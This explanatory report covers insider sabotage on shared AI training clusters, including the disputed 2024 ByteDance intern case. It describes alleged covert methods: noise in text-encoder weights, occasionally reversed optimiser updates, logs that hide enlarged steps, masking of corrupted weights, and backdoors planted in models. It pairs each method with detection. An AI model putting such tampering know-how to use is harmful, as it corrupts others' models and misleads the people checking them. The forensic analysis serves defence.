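# Insider sabotage and access control on shared GPU clusters for AI training

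## How a shared training cluster works and what an insider can reach

Companies and universities train large AI models on clusters of hundreds or thousands of servers, connected by a fast network so that they work much like a single machine. Each server usually has four or eight graphics processors (GPUs). Most teams share a cluster with others, running jobs at the same time and relying on the same storage and system software, so a person with an ordinary account may be able to affect someone else's work. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the system, such as an employee, intern, contractor or administrator. Sabotage is deliberate damage to the system or to what it produces. The best-documented case in AI training dates from 2024, when ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused a former intern of disrupting colleagues' work.

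Two operators of shared clusters have published detailed accounts of their day-to-day operations. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swiss teams trained Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on a national supercomputer that also serves climate research and other sciences. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers eleven months on two Meta clusters of about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. Both papers are about reliability, not security, and file permissions vary between clusters, but jobs take much the same route on all clusters.

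### From login to the first training step

A researcher logs in, writes a short script that names the program, the files and the number of GPUs, and submits it to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. Alps and the Meta clusters both use a scheduler called Slurm. Meta's larger cluster received about 7,200 jobs a day. Most needed less than one full server, while a large job had to wait until Slurm could give it all its GPUs at once. Ordinary users can normally cancel only their own jobs, but administrators can cancel anyone's and set the priorities that let a large job push smaller ones off the machines.

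The job also needs a software environment, meaning the Python packages, communication libraries and GPU code that the training program depends on. On Alps, each team supplies its own environment, packed into a file called a container, and writes its own launch scripts. On Meta's clusters, home directories and Python environments sat on network storage that users could read and write. The owner of such a directory can change it, and so can administrators and members of any project group the owner has given write access. When a job starts, it runs whatever code is there with the permissions of the person who launched it, so anyone who can write to a colleague's environment can partly control that colleague's next job.

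Training data also comes from shared storage. The Apertus team stored about 63 terabytes of text in some 2,800 files on a file system that unrelated projects were also using. Meta served datasets through a read-only cache, so a training job could not alter them, but whoever prepared a dataset still could. A scheduler keeps jobs apart on the GPUs, but the jobs still share a file system, which holds most of what an ordinary insider can reach in someone else's run.

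Research teams have reasons to keep write access broad. Kokolis and colleagues put ease of use first in their design because research workloads change constantly and nobody can predict what the next one will need. Engineers also change large runs while they are under way. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17.3% of incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months were manual restarts, in which engineers stopped a run to change its code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days. If every change needed a colleague's approval, the GPUs might sit idle during the wait.

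Debugging also encourages teams to grant broad access. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster in South Korea on which five organisations shared one monitoring system. Together they traced a storage bottleneck that appeared only when about 60 servers ran at once. Lablup, which makes cluster-management software, argues that no single team could have isolated it. Shared monitoring requires only read access, but engineers need more to repair a fault, and people tend to leave those permissions in place afterwards. Reuse is another reason to grant broad access, because continuing from last month's model or borrowing a colleague's working environment is easiest when the whole group can open and edit the directory.

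### The training loop

Once the job is running, the program repeats one short calculation a very large number of times. A model is a long list of numbers called weights. In each step the program runs a batch of text through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss), and works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. That rate of change is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

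new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls how far each weight moves. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.498. Large runs use refinements of this rule. Meta used one called AdamW for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). AdamW also keeps running averages of past gradients, known as the optimiser state.

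Each term on the right-hand side comes from a source that somebody can edit. After a restart, the old weights come from a saved file. The learning rate comes from the run's settings, and the gradient depends on both the data and the code. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so an error can affect later steps. How long the effect lasts varies, and research on faulty hardware gives some idea of the range. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and cause lasting damage, and the errors with the largest initial effect are not necessarily the most harmful.

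On a cluster, different GPUs process different slices of the batch and so arrive at different gradients. Before the weights can change, the GPUs must combine them:

gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here N is the number of slices. Computing this sum is a collective operation, a step in which all participating GPUs must exchange data before any can continue. The sum is incomplete until the last contribution arrives, so every other GPU has to wait for the slowest. If one GPU never contributes, PyTorch, the usual training framework, stops waiting after a set time, which Kokolis and colleagues put at several minutes. Wan and colleagues describe hangs that produced no log entries for 30 or 60 minutes. The GPU that reports the timeout may be healthy, since the fault lies with the one that failed to join.

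Most large training runs still stop entirely when one part fails, but engineers have begun to change this. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job divided into groups of several thousand GPUs, so that a failure takes one group offline while the others continue. At about 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

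The collective operation spreads errors as well as delays. Wan and colleagues warn that a corrupted gradient from one server can contaminate the update on every server, and that summing the gradients hides where the error began.

### Checkpoints, seeds and logs

Because jobs stop so often, the program regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy from which the run can resume. According to *MoFa* (2025), it holds the weights, the optimiser state and the random number seeds. Apertus saved one every 250 steps, to shared disks. The interval is a compromise, and Kokolis and colleagues give the classic approximation for the best one:

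best interval = √(2 × time to write a checkpoint ÷ failures per unit of time)

By their figures (five minutes to write a checkpoint and 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day), a job on 4,096 GPUs should save about every 66 minutes. They found that larger jobs typically save hourly. At that rate, a stop at a random moment destroys half an hour of work on average, or roughly 2,000 GPU-hours for a job of that size, not counting the restart. Losing the checkpoints would destroy far more work. The account that runs the job can normally overwrite them, and often the project group can too, but some teams keep a copy elsewhere. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a scheduled task that sent completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage.

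A random seed is the starting number that fixes a program's "random" choices, such as the order in which it reads the data. Two runs with the same seed, code and data should give identical results if the arithmetic is also repeatable. On GPUs it often isn't, because the fastest methods can give slightly different results each time. For a diagnostic test, Salpekar and colleagues switched those methods off, trained on single servers for a fixed number of steps and compared the checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differed was suspect. After a code change meant only to improve speed, ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind a run by several steps and check that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit.

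The program also keeps logs. ByteDance's monitoring collects the loss, gradient size, error messages and hardware events, and treats a fivefold jump in the loss as a sign of a fault. Such logs usually sit in a directory that the job's owner can edit. They record what the program did, but seldom who changed a file beforehand. Even a cluster with excellent training logs may lack an audit log, which records who did what and when, and is kept where the people it covers cannot alter it.

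After training ends, someone converts the last checkpoint into the format the model's users need, which gives one more person write access to the weights.

### Three kinds of harm

The simplest harm is stopping a run, which security engineers call a loss of availability. It requires no access to the model, because a run stops when anything that every GPU waits for becomes unavailable, including storage that is overloaded. It is also the most visible harm, because the team knows within minutes or hours that something is wrong, even if it cannot tell what. The loss is mostly time and computing.

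An insider can instead damage the integrity of the result. The run continues, but the weights are wrong, and the team gets a poor model or draws a false conclusion from an experiment. Hardware faults show how small the cause can be. In one case at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced the trouble to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. A spike like that gives investigators something to find, but a modest, steady loss of quality looks like a bad research idea, and a team may abandon a good method because of it.

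Covert tampering is an attack on integrity in which the altered model still passes its usual tests. The model is then deployed with an altered tendency or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. The damage affects users as well as the team, and it may begin months after the insider's access has ended.

A falling loss is weak protection against either form of corruption. *Plumbline* (2026) describes an accidental example with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A conversion error swapped rows and columns in part of each of the model's 32 expert blocks. The affected tables of numbers were square, so no size check caught the mistake. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of the correct 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed the checks for stable training. Someone who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed the problem at once, but the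 automatic checks did not cover it. The engineers found the error by reading the conversion code. An insider trying to stay hidden would presumably avoid causing such a high starting loss.

Stealing weights or data requires only read access and doesn't disturb the training run. Sabotage requires write access or control of a job, so measures that stop large files from leaving the building do little against an insider who edits a file there.

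Accidents are harder to distinguish from sabotage because the effects can be identical. While the Apertus team prepared its training text, the load on storage temporarily made the file system less available to other users, and other people's jobs later slowed Apertus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that crashed because credentials had expired. On a Meta research cluster, one failing 1,024-GPU job restarted 35 times and pushed other jobs off the machines 548 times. None of these disruptions was intentional. The failure itself rarely provides evidence of intent, so investigators have to look at who changed what, when, and whether the problems repeatedly affect one team.

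### How often training fails without any sabotage

The usual figures on training interruptions, now dated, come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. It attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

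Newer figures exist, though each operator counts slightly different things. The table converts them to a common rate, assuming eight GPUs per server. The intervals and all but two of the rates are calculated from the published counts.

| Source and job | GPUs | Failures counted | Per 1,000 servers a day | One every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
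| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | about 16,000, many jobs | rate only | 6.5 | varies with job size |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job | 9,600 | 155 | 1.4 | 14 hours |
| Wan and colleagues, one-month job | 9,600 | 94 | 2.6 | 8 hours |
| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 4.9 | 3.2 days |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | rate only | 2.3 | 2.6 hours |

The ByteDance rows exclude manual restarts. Meta's large training jobs seem to have become more reliable per server since Llama 3, but the jobs have grown, so each still stops every few hours. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Their own failure rate of 2.3 would give one about every 50 minutes, whereas 18 minutes implies a rate close to the 6.5 of Meta's older research cluster, so the 18-minute figure is best read as a pessimistic planning estimate.

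A few deliberate stops are hard to detect among ordinary failures. Llama 3's training averaged 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day, and if failures are independent, chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 2.8 in either direction. One extra stop a day would be hard to notice on any single day. Over all 54 days, it would add 54 stops to a total that typically varies by only about 20, which should be noticeable if the underlying failure rate were constant. But that rate changes over time. On Meta's larger research cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day within a year.

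Sabotage is easier to spot when failures are sorted by cause. Many hardware faults leave an error code, but a person can stop a job through software without leaving one. Meta attributed 54 of the interruptions in Llama 3's training to software bugs, an average of one a day, so a daily act of sabotage would have doubled that category while adding only 13% to the total. Sorting is imperfect because different causes can look the same. ByteDance's largest jobs hung 26 times in one month, all with the same outward symptom, and engineers traced 21 of the hangs to infrastructure and 5 to user code. Slow servers are even harder to diagnose because they may produce no error code, and Lablup's operators recognised theirs only by comparing speeds across sessions.

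Corrupted results also have a background rate, but it is much less certain because operators can count only the cases they detect. Llama 3's engineers attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption, in which hardware returns a wrong answer without signaling an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. At Meta's 32,000-GPU scale, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days.

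Even a job that fails repeatedly is not suspicious in itself. Lablup studied 12 episodes in which its software kept restarting a failed job. The software made 73 attempts in all, and only a third of the episodes ended with the job running again. Because restarts are automated, people look at few of these failures. Meta's staff had to intervene substantially only three times in 54 days of training Llama 3. If an insider deliberately stops a job in a way that resembles a routine fault, the software may restart it without anyone asking why it stopped.

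## ByteDance, 2024: what happened and what is disputed

In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, and accused him of attacking his own team's training jobs. Tian admits stopping jobs that belonged to another intern but disputes most of the rest, including whose work he damaged, why he did it and how long it went on. He says it lasted about ten days, ByteDance says two months, and a group of former colleagues says nearly five.

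Most of the details became public only in October 2026, when Tian gave a podcast interview and the former colleagues responded with a long report under their own names. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, compares both accounts with ByteDance's earlier statements and finds contradictions on nearly every point.

### The team and its GPUs

Tian joined ByteDance as an undergraduate in 2021 and stayed for three years, during which he moved to Peking University for graduate study. According to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, he belonged to the commercialisation technology team, which was on the business side but also researched image and video generation. Interns led several of the team's projects. Tian ran one that used more than 1,000 GPUs to build a text-to-image version of VAR, a method that generates a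 picture by predicting a coarse version and then successively finer ones.

Two neighbouring projects matter to the dispute. LlamaGen, led by another intern, also generated images and used fewer than 100 GPUs. ByteDance started Goku, a video-generation project with many contributors, in April 2024, two months after OpenAI showed its video model Sora. According to the former colleagues, VAR and Goku at first had about the same number of GPUs. In June a Chinese competitor, Kuaishou, released a video model, and ByteDance's managers began to give Goku priority, including first access to newly rented GPUs.

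The intern's broad access is easier to understand from the work than from the job title. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a second commentary on the same site, points out that anyone running a 1,000-GPU project has to log in to training machines and change their software, and that editing PyTorch's source code is a normal part of debugging a large job. By the colleagues' account, the shared storage also let members of the group read and write one another's directories, which saved them from copying terabytes of data. The commentary adds, plausibly but without a source, that ByteDance's security staff were watching for outside intruders and data leaks, not for one researcher interfering with another's experiment.

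### How colleagues found the code

The only step-by-step account of the discovery comes from the former colleagues, through press summaries of their report. They say that Goku's training kept failing from May to July 2024 in ways nobody could reproduce. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock and met every morning and evening to hand over. Tian was in the chat group where they discussed the faults, and he attended the meetings. The colleagues allege that he used what he learned to adjust his code so that their next round of checks would miss it.

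On the morning of 30 July, a team member looking into a failing machine found that someone had altered the part of PyTorch that feeds data to the training program. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by a Chinese news site, says the discovery was accidental. The machine's login records showed only two users, its owner and Tian. When the team leader asked Tian why he had logged in, he said he wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence and did not pursue the matter further that day.

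On 31 July another colleague found a collection of scripts in Tian's personal directory. Everyone working on the faults spent the day comparing the scripts with the failures of the previous months. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian, and the company dismissed him in August.

Tian says that once the company had found him out, he could not log in to anything, even Feishu, its messaging software, but he gave no date or hour (杨, 2026, *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*). In the colleagues' chronology, at least one night passed between the first question about the login and the discovery of the scripts, and the press accounts mention no suspension in between. A person who knows he is under suspicion can still delete files during such an interval, but the colleagues say the files were still in place the next day.

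Tian also says he explained himself at a large video meeting at the end of July and apologised to everyone present. If he remembers the date correctly, the meeting took place almost immediately after the discovery.

### Rumours, a lawsuit and a prize

The incident became public on 18 October 2024, when messages about it began to circulate in WeChat groups. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* quotes claims from these messages that harmful code had reached more than 8,000 training chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of US dollars. It also quotes a GitHub page where people claiming to be Tian's former co-workers accused him of attacking the cluster for two months.

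Some of this material was of doubtful origin. An anonymous GitHub page carried an audio recording in which Tian appeared to confess, and it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* reports that a second page called the recording a fake the same day. In a widely shared WeChat screenshot, Tian appeared to say that he had left ByteDance after finishing his paper, and that someone else had then exploited a loophole, changed the code and blamed him.

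In a statement on 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training jobs of a research project in its commercialisation technology team, and that it had informed his university and industry bodies. The company denied any effect on its commercial products or its main large models, and called the rumours about 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, 2024). Two days later, Rogelberg (2024) still included $10 million in damages in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

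On 5 November, ByteDance issued a disciplinary notice to all staff. According to the notice, Tian wrote and altered code from June to July 2024 to attack the training jobs of a team research project, which wasted resources. The notice attributed this to dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources.

Later that month ByteDance sued him in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, asking for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Companies and employees often sue each other in China, but The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that a suit against an intern for such a sum is unusual. *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉* (廖, 2024) relates what ByteDance staff told the Chinese press about the decision. They said the company had first left the matter to Tian's university,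 but sued because he kept denying the attacks in public, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading lies about him. The court accepted the case on 28 November.

In December, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, gave a best paper award to the VAR paper, whose first author was Tian. The organisers said they judge papers on scientific merit, regardless of who wrote them. His accusers responded with another web page, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, which alleged attacks on at least two projects over five months.

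The five-month allegation on that page was almost two years old when Tian gave his interview, so his critics did not invent it in reply. But in October 2024 his anonymous accusers had alleged only two months. They may have traced more incidents in the meantime, or different people may have written the two pages.

### The interview and the reply

Tian was in the news again on 7 October 2026. 联合早报's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇初创企业募资3000万美元* relays a Bloomberg report that his new company had raised nearly $30 million at a valuation of $200 million. The company had no name or product yet, but planned to build world models, which predict how objects move and scenes change. Both investors, 5Y Capital and IDG Capital, confirmed their stakes to Bloomberg, according to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*.

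On 12 October the podcast *elsewhere别处发生* released a long interview with Tian. According to Tian, a new intern, whom he called A, joined the team in 2024 and took up GPUs that others needed, then began stopping the programs of colleagues who were too quiet to object. He said the team complained to its leader, but nothing changed. One evening a colleague told him he hadn't submitted any jobs because A would shut them down. Tian then asked ChatGPT to write a program that could stop or freeze A's jobs, and ran it by hand about five times in about ten days. He described this as a naive kind of justice and as meeting violence with violence, but also called it wrong, immature and impulsive.

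He rejected the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press uses for the affair, and said he had never touched anyone else's experiments. He ended by swearing that his research career should suffer for the rest of his life if he had lied.

The former colleagues published their report within a day of the podcast. Several outlets give the same date for both, while 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) dates the report to the day after. The report is on GitHub in Chinese and English and lists five people who vouch for it, including two joint first authors of the Goku paper and the first author of LlamaGen. The former colleagues allege that Tian began the sabotage in March 2024 with a model file that LlamaGen depended on, and later altered the software on the cluster that Goku used, disguising the damage as random faults. They also allege that he had colleagues test an image generator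 as his own project's model when it was PixArt, an open model from elsewhere. There is no public technical evidence for the PixArt claim.

The main differences are these.

| | ByteDance | Former colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June to July 2024 | March to 30 July 2024 | About ten days |
| Conduct | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Secretly altered shared software and model files | Stopped or froze jobs by hand, about five times |
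| Target | A research project in his team | LlamaGen, then Goku | One intern's jobs |
| Motive | Anger over the allocation of resources | Shortage of GPUs for his own project | Protest at the intern's treatment of others |
| Loss | Wasted resources; 8 million yuan claimed | Months of work by staff in three cities | Disruption to one intern's experiments |

### Duration and targets

Tian's figure of ten days conflicts with both ByteDance's notice and the colleagues' report. ByteDance had access to the machines, the scripts and Tian when it investigated, but it has published its conclusion without the evidence, and it is also his opponent in court. Its notice doesn't confirm the colleagues' version either, since its account starts three months later than theirs and mentions only one research project. The investigators may have found nothing before June, or may have kept to what they could prove.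 In the interview, Tian first denied that his interference was continuous, then corrected himself and said that it was, in a way, though not day and night.

The failure rates in the previous section allow a rough check of the colleagues' account, which describes a program running on about 100 machines. Other operators report between 1.4 and 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, so a job of that size should stop once every day and a half to seven days. The colleagues say Goku's runs at first stopped every day or two, which is close to the normal range, but later could hardly last two or three hours. That would mean at least eight stops a day, about twelve times the highest expected rate, and five manual stoppages could not account for it. If the colleagues' description is accurate, something else was badly wrong with Goku. Tian was not necessarily the cause, because a new project's own code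 can also crash often. The evidence connecting him to the failures is the scripts and the login record.

The accounts of who was targeted could partly overlap. If A was working on Goku, stopping A's jobs would also have delayed the rest of the project, and Tian could sincerely believe that he had targeted one person. 字母榜 makes a similar point, that nobody could attack a team project and affect only one member. This does not reconcile the accounts of LlamaGen, a different project with a different lead. The colleagues' main evidence about LlamaGen is a record of a March 2024 code change that they attribute to Tian. An independent examination of ByteDance's own copy of that record could resolve much of the dispute.

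ByteDance said its commercial products were unaffected, which may be true but misleading. If the target was Goku, it was a research project that the company cared about. ByteDance published the finished models in early 2025, and The Decoder's *Goku models from ByteDance can generate realistic product videos without human actors* describes a version for making advertisements, which ByteDance said could cut their production cost by 99%.

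### Motive

Tian says he never lacked GPUs. His colleagues say his project was very short of them, and that the attacks moved to Goku as Goku's share grew. The timing fits their explanation for the summer but less well for March, when LlamaGen was using fewer than 100 GPUs and Goku did not yet exist. Rivalry between two image-generation projects might explain an attack on LlamaGen, but that is speculation, and the colleagues themselves say large-scale competition for computing power had not yet begun in March.

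Tian's own explanation, that stopping A's jobs would return A's excess GPUs to everyone else, has a similar difficulty. Cancelling a job releases its GPUs, but a frozen job normally holds them until it times out or someone notices. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) argues on these grounds that the alleged methods wasted computing power instead of freeing it. Some clusters take GPUs away from idle jobs, so freezing a job could have had the effect Tian describes, though more slowly than cancelling it. Code that let a run continue while quietly spoiling the result would free no GPUs, so Tian's stated motive cannot explain the code his colleagues attribute to him, if he wrote it.

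His account partly agrees with ByteDance's. The company said he was dissatisfied with the allocation of resources, which is also true of someone who objects to one intern taking everyone's GPUs. ByteDance did not specify whether he wanted them for himself or for others. He is the only source for his description of A's behaviour, and he did not name A.

### What it cost

The rumoured loss of tens of millions of dollars is the least supported figure in the case. It came from unsigned messages, and ByteDance denied it and then sued for $1.1 million. If ByteDance could have proved a loss of $10 million, it would have had good reason to sue for more.

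Press reports give no breakdown of the 8 million yuan claim, but its size can still be compared with Tian's account. If a job ran on 100 servers with eight GPUs each, and each stoppage destroyed half an hour of work and left the GPUs idle for another hour, five stoppages would waste 6,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that loss would be $12,000, while ByteDance's claim would equal 550,000 GPU-hours, or about 29 days of the whole job's computing. The prices and sizes are assumptions, but the gap is so wide that the two sides must be describing different events, unless most of the claim was for something other than computing.

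Staff time is the most obvious likely loss. The colleagues describe working shifts in three cities during the worst one or two months, and 凤凰网科技 reports that engineers from outside the research group, who had come to help stabilise the training, also lost time. None of the accounts gives a figure for the time lost. Some researchers began to doubt their own technical judgment as experiments kept failing. Tian accepts that he wasted people's time, but denies that he harmed any research or papers apart from A's.

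### How far to trust each account

The colleagues' report is the most detailed source and the easiest to check, because its witnesses gave their names and published code. 凤凰网科技 looked up three of them and confirmed that all had worked at ByteDance and that Goku lists two of them as joint first authors, so they were in a position to know. The check could not establish who wrote the code or when, and the witnesses' own work had suffered. They also had another purpose in publishing, since the report urges investors and partners to verify Tian's record before dealing with him. 快科技 and Z Finance both caution that the report's allegations are one-sided.

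The interview is good evidence for what he admitted against his own interest, which is that he deliberately interfered with a colleague's jobs and used a program to do it. It is much weaker evidence for what he denied, and his oath carried no legal penalty. He told the podcast that he had never denied his conduct or blamed anyone else, but ByteDance staff said in November 2024 that he had repeatedly done both. He said he went to the police because the company had asked him who was behind the online posts and he wanted the police to find out. Both versions of the police visit could be true. The two accounts of his denials are harder to reconcile, but nobody has authenticated the screenshot in which he seems to blame another person.

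### The judgment and the appeal

The court found that Tian had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about $69,000 at the same exchange rate. The text of the judgment is not public, and this account comes from press reports. The most direct is by Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the judgment, according to 虎嗅网. Bloomberg also reported that Tian forfeited all his internship pay. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years' pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it is unclear whether he lost his pay on top of the 500,000 yuan or as part of it. He also says that the court rejected the company's other demands, including the public apology, and that he considers the result fair.

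The press reports do not date the ruling against Tian, but it almost certainly came after the NeurIPS award, not shortly before it as 杨 writes. The court accepted the case only on 28 November 2024, and Shine's *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle* described the dispute as ongoing when the conference announced the prize.

ByteDance had sued in tort, the law of wrongful damage, where a claimant normally has to prove the loss and its cause. Breach of contract can require less. Stopping a colleague's jobs, as Tian admits he did, would presumably violate an internship agreement however many times he did it. The finding is therefore consistent with both his account and his colleagues', and without the text an outsider cannot tell which facts the judges accepted. The civil court was not deciding whether his conduct was a crime, though some Chinese commentators have inferred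 from the result that it was not.

ByteDance appealed. On 16 October 2026, 字母榜 reported that the appeal was still pending and that no court had made findings on the colleagues' allegations. Tian had not replied publicly to the colleagues' report when Z Finance published its article on 15 October.

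## The tampering alleged at ByteDance, and how each kind could be traced

Tian Keyu admits that he stopped or froze another intern's jobs, but he told the podcast that talk of viruses and attacks was groundless. His former colleagues allege that he also corrupted files that other people's runs depended on, changed how the software updated weights and shuffled data, and left hidden code on shared storage. ByteDance has said only that he wrote and altered code to attack training jobs.

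The colleagues' main allegations have hardly changed in two years. The anonymous version that ChinaTalk quoted in October 2024 already included altered random seeds, a changed optimiser, processes killed at random, a backdoor in checkpoints and edits to colleagues' model weights. Later versions add detail and sometimes contradict one another, which matters because different methods leave different traces. The colleagues also allege that some of the code made monitoring figures and file details look normal, so the most useful records are those that neither a job nor its owner can rewrite.

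### Noise in the text encoder

To learn from captions, an image generator needs them as features, which are numbers that represent each caption's meaning. LlamaGen used T5, an open language model from Google, to produce these features. The image model then learns which pictures go with which features. T5 doesn't change during this training, so a team can compute the features once, save them on shared storage and reuse them.

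The colleagues allege that Tian mixed random noise into this stage in March 2024. If the features no longer match the captions, the image model cannot learn how words relate to pictures, but the job keeps running and may not produce an error. According to Z Finance, LlamaGen's images broke up into patches of colour, and its FID score, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose above 80 (lower is better). The project's lead spent weeks adjusting the optimiser and the learning rate, and also suspected that the storage system was losing data. These were sensible guesses, since a bad setting is usually the reason a new method fails to learn.

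The accounts disagree about which file contained the noise. 字母榜 and 虎嗅网 say it was T5's weights, while Z Finance says it was the saved features. T5's weights are public, and Hugging Face, the website that distributes them, publishes a hash for each large file. An investigator could hash the shared copy and compare the result with the published hash. The largest version of T5 has 11 billion weights, or about 44 gigabytes at four bytes each, which a server can hash in minutes. The features have no public hash, because the team computed them itself. An investigator would have to run a few hundred captions through a clean copy of T5 and compare the results with the saved features, allowing for small rounding differences.

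The repair is consistent with both versions. 快科技 reports that training recovered after the lead downloaded T5's weights again, which suggests the fault was in the weights. But Z Finance says he also cleared the saved files, which would have forced the program to recompute the features, so the two steps together would have fixed either problem.

Replacing the file would also have fixed accidental damage, such as an incomplete download or a storage error. But those accidents usually damage part of a file or make it unreadable. Noise spread evenly through billions of weights, in a file that still loads, would be very hard to explain as a disk fault. If ByteDance kept the bad copy, subtracting the official weights from it would show which kind of damage it had.

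A hash can show that a file changed but not who changed it. To identify who did, the colleagues rely on a record from ByteDance's internal code server of a code change made under Tian's name in March 2024. Git, the usual system for tracking code, lets users choose the author name on a change, so the server's log of which account uploaded it would be better evidence. That log wouldn't show whether the uploader also ran the code on a colleague's file, but the storage system's record of who wrote to the file would, if ByteDance kept one.

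### Updates in the wrong direction

The colleagues say that Tian changed the optimiser so that it sometimes moved the weights towards a higher loss. A model with a single weight, w, and a loss of w²/2 shows the effect. The gradient of this loss is w itself. With w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the correct and reversed steps are:

correct: 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9

reversed: 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1

The correct step lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, and the reversed one raises it to 0.605. After ten correct steps the weight would be about 0.35, and after ten reversed steps it would be about 2.59.

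A team would notice within minutes if every step went the wrong way. Z Finance describes a less obvious version, in which the reversal happened only occasionally and on only some of the GPUs. In the example, a single reversed step does little harm because it roughly cancels one correct step (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). The larger problem is that the GPUs' copies of the model diverge. In the simplest form of distributed training, each GPU holds its own copy, and the copies stay identical because every GPU applies the same averaged gradient. If one GPU applies it backwards, its weight becomes 1.1 while the others have 0.9, and from then on the GPUs average gradients from different models.

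To the engineers, this might look like a loss that falls slowly and then jumps. A learning rate that is too high or a GPU that makes arithmetic errors can cause the same pattern. Comparing hashes of the weights across GPUs would quickly narrow down the cause, because copies that should be identical should have the same hash. Many large jobs divide the weights among GPUs instead of copying them, and in those jobs the check works only between GPUs that hold the same part.

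Engineers can also recompute a single step from a checkpoint, using the batch that the run used next and a clean copy of the optimiser, and compare the result with the weights the run produced. This is more reliable than checking whether an update points against the current gradient, because AdamW also takes past gradients into account and can legitimately move a weight with the current gradient for a while. Faulty hardware could also cause a mismatch, but it is not the explanation if the installed optimiser has a plus sign where the official release has a minus.

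### Updates larger than the log reports

虎嗅网 describes another alleged change, which doubled the size of each step while the log still showed ordinary values. The run would then behave as if the learning rate were too high, but its recorded settings would look normal, so an engineer might reasonably blame the data or the model's design.

Engineers can use checkpoints to measure the size of an update independently of the log. The size is the distance the weights move, which is the square root of the sum of each weight's squared change. If the log records an update of size 1.0 but the checkpoints saved immediately before and after it differ by 2.0, the log does not match the actual change in the weights.

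This works only if the checkpoints are one step apart, and most teams save far less often. Apertus saved every 250 steps. If each update has size 1.0, 250 updates can move the weights by any distance up to 250, because steps in different directions partly cancel. If the directions were unrelated, the distance would be about 16 (the square root of 250), and doubling every step would make it about 32. Either distance could occur with an honest log, so the routine checkpoints would not expose the doubling. To detect it, someone would have to save checkpoints at two consecutive steps or recompute one step.

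The press accounts also differ on what was too large. 虎嗅网 says it was the step, and Z Finance says it was the gradient. The difference matters with AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If every gradient doubles, the average soon doubles too, and the step returns to almost its normal length. If Goku was trained with AdamW, as most large models are, a constant doubling of the gradient would have done little lasting harm and could not explain months of failed runs. An independent engineer could settle this by running the code on a small model.

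Z Finance lists another change of this kind, code that replaced invalid numbers with zeros when a program loaded damaged weights, so that a ruined model could go on training for days. Such code is weak evidence of sabotage, because engineers sometimes write it to keep a run going. Counting the invalid numbers in the saved file before any program loads it would show whether the run had already broken down.

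### Data shuffled by the clock

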